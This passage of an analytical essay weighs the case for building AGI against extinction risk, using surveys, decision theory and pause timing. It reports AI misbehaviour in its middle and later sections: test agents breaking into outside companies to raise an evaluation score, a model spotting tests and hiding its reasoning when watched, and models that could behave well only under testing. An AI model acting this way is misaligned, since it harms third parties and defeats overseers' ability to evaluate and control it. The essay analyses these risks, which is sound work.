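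The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste* makes Barnett's position harder to defend. If a civilisation of AI successors would be worth 90% as much as one in which humanity survived, a takeover would lose only a tenth of the future's value. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still be worth about a million years of delay. If the successors' civilisation were worth 99.9% as much, the same reduction would be worth about 10,000 years. Barnett therefore has to show that the successors' future would be, on average, at least as good as ours, and not just that they could have valuable lives.

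Even if replacing humanity with AI were as good on average as human survival, uncertainty about whether AI systems can feel would be a reason to wait. If humans survive and learn that AI systems can have wonderful lives, they can still create them, but if AI replaces humanity and turns out to feel nothing, nobody can undo it. Barnett objects that this treats human control as neutral, when people might never choose to create those happy AI systems even if they learned that it would be best. That is a fair reason to put less value on keeping the choice open, but it would have no value only if people were certain to ignore what they had learned.

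Barnett's challenge succeeds against anyone who assumes that human extinction would mean the loss of all future value. It does not show that a utilitarian should be indifferent to delay, and Barnett accepts that a consistent utilitarian case for delay is possible. He objects more narrowly that people who favour delay rarely offer evidence about what AI successors would be like.

### The charge of suicidal compassion

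Some people fear that utilitarians in the AI industry would welcome the future Barnett describes. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy AI systems. He calls their influence an "insider threat".

His reasoning begins with Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets so much more pleasure out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Conscious AI could be such a creature. If a data centre could produce more pleasure from a watt of power than a human could, giving AI systems all the power would maximise total welfare. Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Carl Shulman call such beings "super-beneficiaries". They describe a compromise in which these beings would get 99.99% of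 all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%, which Hendrycks likens to keeping humanity in a terrarium.

A compromise that reserved 0.01% of the supercluster's stars for humans would leave them a billion stars by Bostrom's count, or about one for every eight people alive today. But Hendrycks is right that a strict total utilitarian would want those stars too, since on Bostrom's figures they could support 10³⁴ digital minds. Hendrycks worries less about the compromise itself than about what happens if nobody can guarantee it. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control of AI permanently, a utilitarian might see this as a huge loss of future welfare and be tempted to release an AI that could take over.

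The essay gives less evidence that people at AI companies would do this. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It also lists personal ties between Anthropic's leaders and the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. One person's estimate is weak evidence, and ties such as a marriage or a shared house reveal little about what someone would do with a superintelligence. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Effective altruists have also spent years warning about it. A utilitarian has a strong reason to be careful too, because an AI with the wrong goals would be no more likely to maximise its own happiness than ours.

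Other critics object that Hendrycks rejects impartiality only because he dislikes its conclusions. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied about slavery, and they were wrong. Philosophers often reject a theory because of its conclusions, as many reject utilitarianism because of Transplant, the case of a surgeon who kills one patient to save five. But this method is less reliable when the people judging a conclusion would lose by it, as slave owners would have and as humans would here.

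The comparison with slavery has limits, because slave owners objected to losing their power over other people, whereas humans would be objecting to their own deaths. The conclusion that AI should replace us also relies on the total view, on which creating new welfare can make up for destroying existing welfare. Impartiality alone does not imply it, since a person could give an existing AI the same moral weight as an existing human and still deny that anyone may kill eight billion people to make room for happier beings.

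Hendrycks therefore gives up more than he needs to. He recommends Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why parents may put their own children first, and it rules out replacing humanity. But it could also seem to justify caring less about people of another nation or race. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism, but anyone who weights people by connection has to explain why shared nationality or race doesn't count, a problem that defenders of an impartial theory don't have.

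### If AGI could suffer

AI systems could instead be miserable. Beckers, in *AAAI*, argues that anyone who believes in superintelligence should take this possibility seriously. If a machine can be far more intelligent than any human, there is no obvious reason why it could not also suffer far more, which Beckers calls "supersuffering". This could also happen because developers can copy software and run it very fast. A single bug might cause billions of copies to suffer for what felt like years before anyone noticed.

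Beckers then gives three reasons to think the expected benefits to humanity could not justify this risk. First, AI might also cause humans extreme suffering or wipe them out, which could make its expected benefit negative. Second, humanity might flourish just as well in the long run without AI. Third, even if the expected benefit exists, we should count an AI's suffering equally with our own, and preventing suffering matters more than creating pleasure.

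To support that last claim, Beckers imagines a button with an even chance of breaking one person's leg or healing someone else's. Most people think it would be wrong to press it, but that might be because nobody agreed to the gamble rather than because pain counts for more than relief. Beckers acknowledges that a strict utilitarian could reject this asymmetry and weigh the chance of "superpleasure" against the chance of supersuffering.

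Counting the welfare of AI systems could change whether AGI is a net benefit. Suppose that AGI makes eight billion people 20 points happier, on a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad, and that this requires 80 billion conscious copies of the AI. If each copy's experience is 10 points below zero, their suffering is five times as large as the human gain, so a 20% chance of this outcome would be enough to cancel the expected benefit. If each copy is 10 points above zero, the total gain is six times what humans alone receive. A utilitarian who has no idea which is more likely can't say whether AGI would be a net benefit, even though humans gain in both cases.

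The strict person-affecting view avoids the problem only by giving no weight to the suffering of AI systems that do not exist yet. Most people attracted to person-affecting views would not accept this. They hold what Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, calls the Procreation Asymmetry, which is that we have no duty to create happy people but do have a duty not to create miserable ones. Applied to AI, this gives no weight to the happy machines that Hendrycks fears and full weight to the suffering ones. Bostrom leaves digital minds out of his 2026 calculation, although he considers them important, so we cannot use his figures to judge whether a benefit to living people would outweigh suffering on this scale.

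In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that we should never risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Since there is no accepted theory of consciousness, nobody can calculate how likely such an increase is, and he thinks running an incalculable risk of this size is unethical. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that his argument rests on a category error.

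This is more persuasive than Beckers's conclusion that the mere possibility of supersuffering outweighs the benefits to humanity. That conclusion would hold however unlikely supersuffering was, so it faces the general problem of how to weigh tiny probabilities of vast harm. But Metzinger's exception for very good reasons still leaves open the main question of whether AGI's expected benefits are good enough reasons to build it. Disease causes enormous suffering, and anyone who puts preventing suffering first has to count relieving disease as a reason to build AGI. Making comfortable people wealthier would be a much weaker reason.

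Metzinger's ban applies to conscious AI, not to AGI as such. He sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness, and he lists conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer, including having a conscious model of itself. If engineers could build AGI that failed at least one of these conditions, humanity could have the benefits without the suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could have something that regulates behaviour as pain does without the experience of suffering. Metzinger expects that suffering could be commercially attractive if it made AI systems learn faster, so companies might have little incentive to find out whether it can be avoided. He also admits that the research he recommends to prevent artificial suffering could be what first creates it.

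## How far the estimates can be trusted, and how much caution they call for

To test step 3, we have to compare the probability of catastrophe with the break-even risk. Published estimates of that probability range from under 1% to about 50%, and nobody can check them against experience. Even someone who trusted one of these estimates would have to decide whether maximising expected value is a sound rule when everyone could die.

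### The current range of estimates

The research group AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent saw a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The median in 2023 was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the group thinks staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

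A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on shorter-range questions, have been much less worried. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives their median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 as 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Both figures come from a tournament that ended before the release of ChatGPT.

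Newer panels have considered smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, set its threshold at harms such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so these forecasts are of little use for estimating the risk of extinction.

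Several prominent researchers also gave estimates in the autumn of 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans within a decade. Asked about a figure of 10%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that it did not seem unreasonable, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) defines a takeover as AI systems controlling what happens on Earth and people being unable to stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but not necessarily everyone.

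| Who, and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
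| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High" |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By end of 2050 | Median 70% |
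| 272 experts, 2026 | Harm such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss | Five years | At least 10% in 18 of 24 areas of risk |

AI researchers' risk estimates differ enough to change the answer to step 3. In Jones's second model, with his middle assumption about the value of extra wealth, faster growth alone justified a risk of up to 4.9%, and faster growth with half the mortality justified up to 29%. If we treat permanent disempowerment as being as bad as death, a researcher who puts the risk at 1% would accept AGI in both cases, while one who puts it at 10% or 25% would accept it only if it also halved mortality.

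For someone who trusts all the respondents equally, the mean is a better guide than the median. Expected value depends on the average probability, so thinking a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 35% has the same effect on the calculation as being sure it is 18%.

Surveys also tend to leave out how people will build AGI. A researcher might answer 5% because she expects governments to ban the most dangerous projects. A company could not then use her estimate to justify going ahead without a ban. Christiano avoids this problem by estimating a risk of about 50% if people build AI in the fastest way. He says he hopes the actual risk is much lower because people won't build it that way.

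### Why nobody has a track record

We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained on about a tenth of the days she gave a 10% chance of rain. We can't test forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even experts on AI necessarily lack a record of predicting AGI. Building AI systems is also a different skill from predicting their effects on the world.

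The Forecasting Research Institute scores its panel's forecasts about nearer events, according to *Bloomberg* via Insider.gr. But someone who correctly predicts next year's models may still be wrong about whether people could control a superintelligence.

Researchers' predictions about AI have changed quickly, and they depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2022, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Two years later, the date was 2042. Respondents to that later survey answered 2098 when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The format of an answer can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%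 when people answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they had to answer in the form "1 in X".

Shendruk objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Christiano largely agrees about the numbers, saying that there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past cases to draw on and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

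This is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to claims that the risk is tiny. Refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the problem, because a company that launches AGI for its expected benefits is acting as if the risk were below the break-even level.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the specific ways a catastrophe might happen. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also trained in microbiology, does this for engineered viruses in the Scripps News article. He argues that a design for a virus is far from enough to make one, because a single error in the sequence, temperature or order of the steps would probably ruin it. Such work can lower the estimate for one route to extinction, but it can't rule out routes nobody has thought of, and a system much more intelligent than people might find some.

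### The developers' evidence

Most of what the public knows about these risks comes from the companies that create them, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. These companies also profit from going ahead. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share sale in history. Even an honest employee might find it hard to conclude that her own project should stop. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a catastrophe would also harm outside scientists, but that they have much less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do.

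Self-interest can also push estimates upwards. A developer who warns that its product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful, and safety researchers' careers depend on there being a danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10 to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". But people who think the risk is much higher are less likely to work for an AI company. It is therefore hard to know whether to adjust a developer's estimate up or down, and evidence that outsiders can check would help.

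In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The report makes several claims that are meant to back one another up. The company thinks that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it had.

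In October, three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to their training or the safeguards. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version of the report also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based their review only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

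The reason for their agreement matters more for AGI than the agreement itself. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are, but this protection will weaken as AI improves, perhaps soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. KSL adds that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

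More testing may not solve the problem. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever enough model could behave well only during tests. Developers would then need to know the model was honest before they could trust the tests of its honesty. Cotra, who works with METR, likewise says there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to seize control. She thinks most companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

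### The Faust parameter and accumulating risk

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person choose a "Faust parameter", which Häggström explains is the highest probability of extinction at which they would still let AI development continue. Aaronson set his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. This is a personal judgement, though it happens to be close to the 1.9% that Jones calculates for economic growth alone under his most cautious assumptions.

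Häggström won't name an acceptable level of risk, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also says developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it. He compares them to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. The example shows that a 1% risk can be too high for a gain as trivial as five minutes, but not that it would be too high for a cure for cancer.

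His main objection is that risks accumulate. If 2% is acceptable for one new model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next one as well, and for the models of every other company. If each release carries an independent risk *p*, the probability of surviving *n* releases is:

survival = (1 − p)ⁿ

When *p* is 2%, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving ten releases and only a 49% chance of surviving 35.

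This objection applies only to misuse of the parameter, because Aaronson himself applied his 2% to AI development as a whole. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. No existing test could show that a risk was that small.

The formula also assumes that the releases are independent. If the danger came from a flaw in a training method that every company used, the models might all be dangerous or all be safe, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. But the risk could also grow with each release as the models became more capable. Past survival doesn't help much in choosing between these possibilities, because we should expect ten safe releases whether the risk is zero or 2% each time.

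### When the probabilities are unknown

In 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023, when the company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of acquiring resources and copying itself without human help, and that more research was needed. The physicists could at least base their calculations on a theory of nuclear reactions, while AI developers have no comparable theory of a superintelligence's goals.

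Philosophers and economists call it deep uncertainty when people have no good basis for choosing one probability over another. One response is to use a range of probabilities. Half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave answers between 1% and 25%. In the toy calculation at the start, building AGI has an expected value of +50 if the risk of catastrophe is 1% and −190 if it is 25%, so a person who accepts the whole range can't use expected value to decide whether to build it.

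Precautionary rules are meant for such cases. The weaker ones require only that people not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for failing to take sensible measures against serious or irreversible harm. Most defenders of AGI could accept that. Stronger versions forbid a dangerous activity until someone has shown it is safe, which would rule out building AGI today. A similar rule in decision theory, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad.

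Maximin ignores probabilities, so it can forbid almost anything. Häggström notes that crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, following John Rawls, would therefore apply the rule only if people have no reliable probabilities, if the option they reject has a realistic and unacceptable worst outcome, and if they care little about any gains beyond what the safer option guarantees.

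The last condition is the hardest for an opponent of AGI to meet. Precaution is a strong argument against risking extinction for economic growth, since wealthy people might care little about becoming wealthier. It is a weaker argument against taking that risk to cure fatal diseases, because people who have those diseases care a great deal about a cure.

Not building AGI is dangerous too, because disease, pandemics and wars will go on killing people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precautionary rules are paralysing because action and inaction both carry risks, so the rules forbid both. Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2% risk is itself precautionary. A cautious person could answer that we understand ordinary diseases far better than we understand superintelligence, and that they have never come close to killing everyone. This gives some reason to prefer the familiar danger,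 unless it becomes large enough to outweigh that reason.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues from evolutionary history for a duty of caution. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. Klotz concludes that general intelligence may be dangerous in itself, even in an AGI with the right goals. This is a useful reminder that solving alignment might not be enough. But humans are a single example, and a species' survival is a poor measure of how good its members' lives are. Intelligence also gives humans some protection against threats that would kill a horseshoe crab, such as an asteroid that humans could deflect.

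### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Expected value causes a different problem when a probability is very small and the outcome is very large. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe it in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In their example, you are about to die, but have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers you a hundred years, at 99.9% of your previous chance, and you accept again. After 50,000 such trades, you have a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

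Each trade increased your expected years of life and looked sensible by itself. Philosophers call accepting every such trade fanaticism. You could instead refuse at some point, but then you would turn down a gain of any size to avoid a tiny reduction in the probability of getting it. Or you could deny that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas show that every option has implications that are very hard to accept.

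The argument for AGI can be distorted by fanaticism, which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit dominate the calculation. Suppose that successful AGI had a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone a billion more years of life, and otherwise left them with the 40 years they already expect. Survivors would have a life expectancy of about 1,040 years, so building AGI would raise average life expectancy at any risk of death below about 96%, even though survivors would almost certainly gain nothing.

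It can equally distort the argument against AGI. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If delaying AGI by ten years reduced the risk of extinction by one in ten million, it would save a billion of those lives in expectation, more than the roughly 620 million people who would die during the delay at the present rate. The total view could therefore justify a delay that withheld a cure from everyone alive, even if the delay almost certainly did nothing to prevent extinction.

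One remedy is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, as Jones's model does for wealth when utility is bounded. Another is to ignore very small probabilities. But a person who ignored every risk of death below 1 in 1,000 could take 700 risks just under that level, and would more likely than not die from one of them.

Defenders of expected value usually reply that the main dispute about AGI does not involve tiny probabilities. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people regularly buy insurance against less likely events. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks we should take that number very seriously but would not forbid the risk on that basis alone. A 10% risk seems alarming without such a calculation. Fanaticism is a more serious worry for claims that depend on billion-year lives,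 or on trillions of future people whom a particular decision is very unlikely to affect.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcome

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may care about the spread of an option's outcomes as well as their expected value, even when all the probabilities are known. Someone might value every extra year of life equally and still refuse Bostrom's coin flip, because she cares more about avoiding the worst result.

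For an option with two possible outcomes, Buchak's rule is:

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and r(*p*) is the weight a person gives to that probability. If r(*p*) equals *p*, the calculation is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(*p*) = *p*², so that a 50% chance of the better outcome counts for only 25%, while a 99% chance counts for about 98%.

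This can explain the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. However a person values the money, these two choices cannot both maximise expected value. Under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, both choices are best if the person values $5 million twice as much as $1 million.

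We can apply the same rule to Bostrom's model, where *x* is the risk that a launch kills everyone. The worst outcome is no more years of life, so a launch that would otherwise give people 1,400 years has a value of (1 − x)² × 1,400. Setting this equal to 40 years without AGI gives:

(1 − x)² = 40/1,400

so 1 − x is about 0.17, and the break-even risk is about 83%.

| Years of life if the launch succeeds | Break-even risk, expected value | Break-even risk, probability squared |
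|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 18% |
| 117 | 66% | 42% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 83% |

This kind of caution matters most when the promised gain is modest. If success added only 20 years of life, a researcher who put the risk at 25% would build AGI under ordinary expected value but not under Buchak's rule, while one who put it at 10% would build it under either. If AGI could give people 1,400 years, every estimate in the table of forecasts would still be far below the break-even level, even with this much caution. To reject a 10% risk in that case, a person would need to be much more cautious than squaring the probability implies, or have some other objection.

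Critics of Buchak's theory argue that someone who follows it may make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Maximizing expected value avoids this problem, which is one of the main reasons many decision theorists still prefer it. Buchak replies that people can foresee such changes and commit themselves to a plan in advance. Committing to a plan is harder for an industry in which several companies decide separately and a new chief executive can reverse an old promise.

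The calculation also treats the 40 years without AGI as certain. Suppose instead that other dangers had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of killing everyone immediately, and that a successful launch would remove them. Squaring the probability of survival for both launching and waiting then raises the break-even risk for 20 extra years from 18% to 22%, because the squaring now penalizes the risk of waiting too.

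Extinction may not be the worst outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that if the future could contain vast suffering, a cautious enough person who counts future people might prefer extinction to risking that suffering. If an AGI that escaped human control could keep people or digital minds alive in misery, Buchak's rule would give that possibility extra weight. The break-even risks above leave it out, so they would then be too high.

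## Building now compared with waiting, narrower AI or not building

Step 4 of the argument is that no available option is better than building AGI. Its defenders usually compare building AGI with never building it, but developers could also build it later, when it might be safer, or use narrower AI to get many of the same benefits.

### Why never building is not safe

Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. A world without AGI would still have nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. He expects such dangers to grow as other powerful technologies arrive, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

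But the death toll overstates what people would lose by giving up AGI, because medicine would keep improving without it. Amodei's forecast that AI would greatly speed up biology implies that people would eventually get most of the same cures anyway, but they would come too late for most people now alive.

Hardly anyone wants to rule out AGI forever. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Never building AGI would be better than delaying it only if AGI could never become safe enough to be worth building, and nobody has to decide that now. The serious alternative to building AGI quickly is therefore to build it later.

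### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing models are about how long people alive today should want to wait. In the simplest one, two things happen during the wait. Safety researchers reduce the risk that a launch kills everyone, by the same proportion each year, and meanwhile people die of other causes. Rearranging his solution gives a rule for when to stop waiting:

launch when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

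As before, m0 is the yearly risk of death without AGI (2.5%) and m1 is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch (0.07%). The new term, r, is the speed of safety progress. If the risk from launching AGI falls by 10% a year, for example from 20% to 18%, r is about 0.105.

If the risk is 20% and falls at that rate, another year of safety work would lower it by about two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, and four-fifths of them, or about 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and loss from waiting a year are therefore nearly equal, and the best wait is only eight months.

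Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point, while the harm from waiting is equivalent to more than one point, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 99% a year, the best wait is only about a year, because almost no risk is left by then.

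The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less (3% discount rate) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

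Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries people would gain by hurrying, while they would still lose the near future if a failed launch killed them. A better life after AGI shortens the wait because each year of delay is spent living the worse life. Curvature lengthens it again because it makes people more reluctant to risk the years they already expect. The launch remains dangerous even with these adjustments, and in the last row a world that starts at a 50% risk waits more than eight years and then launches at a risk of about 21%.

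These waits are short partly because Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate produces the right average remaining lifespan (40 years) but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. At that rate, 22% of people would die within ten years, while the actual toll of 62 million a year, about 0.76% of the world's population, comes to roughly 7.5%.

With 0.76% in the formula and a starting risk of 20%, the best wait before launch is about 11 years instead of eight months, by which time the risk is about 6%. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. So even if only living people count, Bostrom's reasoning supports a much longer delay than the one in his tables.

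Counting future generations makes the best wait even longer. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. If the second risk is 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept a higher risk.

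### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom doubts that safety research improves at a steady pace. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He expects a burst of progress once they can study AGI itself and use its abilities to help them, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The first 1.3 years after AGI arrives would nearly halve the risk, while the five years before would cut it by less than a quarter. If the risk starts at 20% and developers can build AGI without the five-year wait, Bostrom concludes that they should do so, then pause for 1.3 years before launching it.

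This advice depends on rates of progress that nobody has measured. It also depends on AGI being harmless until its developers launch it, because the only AI catastrophe in the model happens at launch. Events in July 2026 make that assumption doubtful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A more capable system could do far more damage during the months researchers spend trying to make it safe.

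Developers would also have to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom adds safety tests to the same scenario, with the starting risk unknown, and finds that they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers act on them.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe.

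Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down sooner than Bostrom proposes, starting now and continuing until they have the security and governance they would need to stop later. Bostrom's plan also requires that security and governance, but a hurried approach leaves less time to develop them.

### How a pause could backfire

A real pause might be much worse than the one in the model, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Regulation might add paperwork without making anything safer. Work could move underground, to less careful countries, or into military projects exempt from the rules. Rival states could cheat, or accuse each other of cheating.

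His list also includes domestic risks. A pause could cause a recession, radicalise campaigners and unite the industry against safety research. Governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce it. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance suddenly when it ended. The pause might also become permanent, and people would never get the benefits of AI.

He is least worried about a leading company that spends some of its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer and do more harm. An international ban would deal better with cheating and military exemptions, but it would be the hardest to lift, since no country could continue development.

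The dangers of pausing that Bostrom lists are real, but they can't all happen to the same pause. Work will move elsewhere if enforcement is weak, while enforcement strict enough to prevent that risks oppression or a permanent ban. Bostrom also gives no probabilities, so his list cannot show that pausing is worse than racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing: the other side might win, the race might start a war, or everyone might lose control of the technology.

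Governments could prepare for a pause without committing to one. Fist and Khan recommend that the United States do this in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They warn that slowing AI could delay cures and other large benefits, and they want policies that would do little harm if the danger proves exaggerated. Preparing without pausing avoids most of the drawbacks on Bostrom's list, but it would help little if AI becomes dangerous before anyone decides to pause.

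### The case for a delay of decades

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a much longer halt. Their 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until people know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

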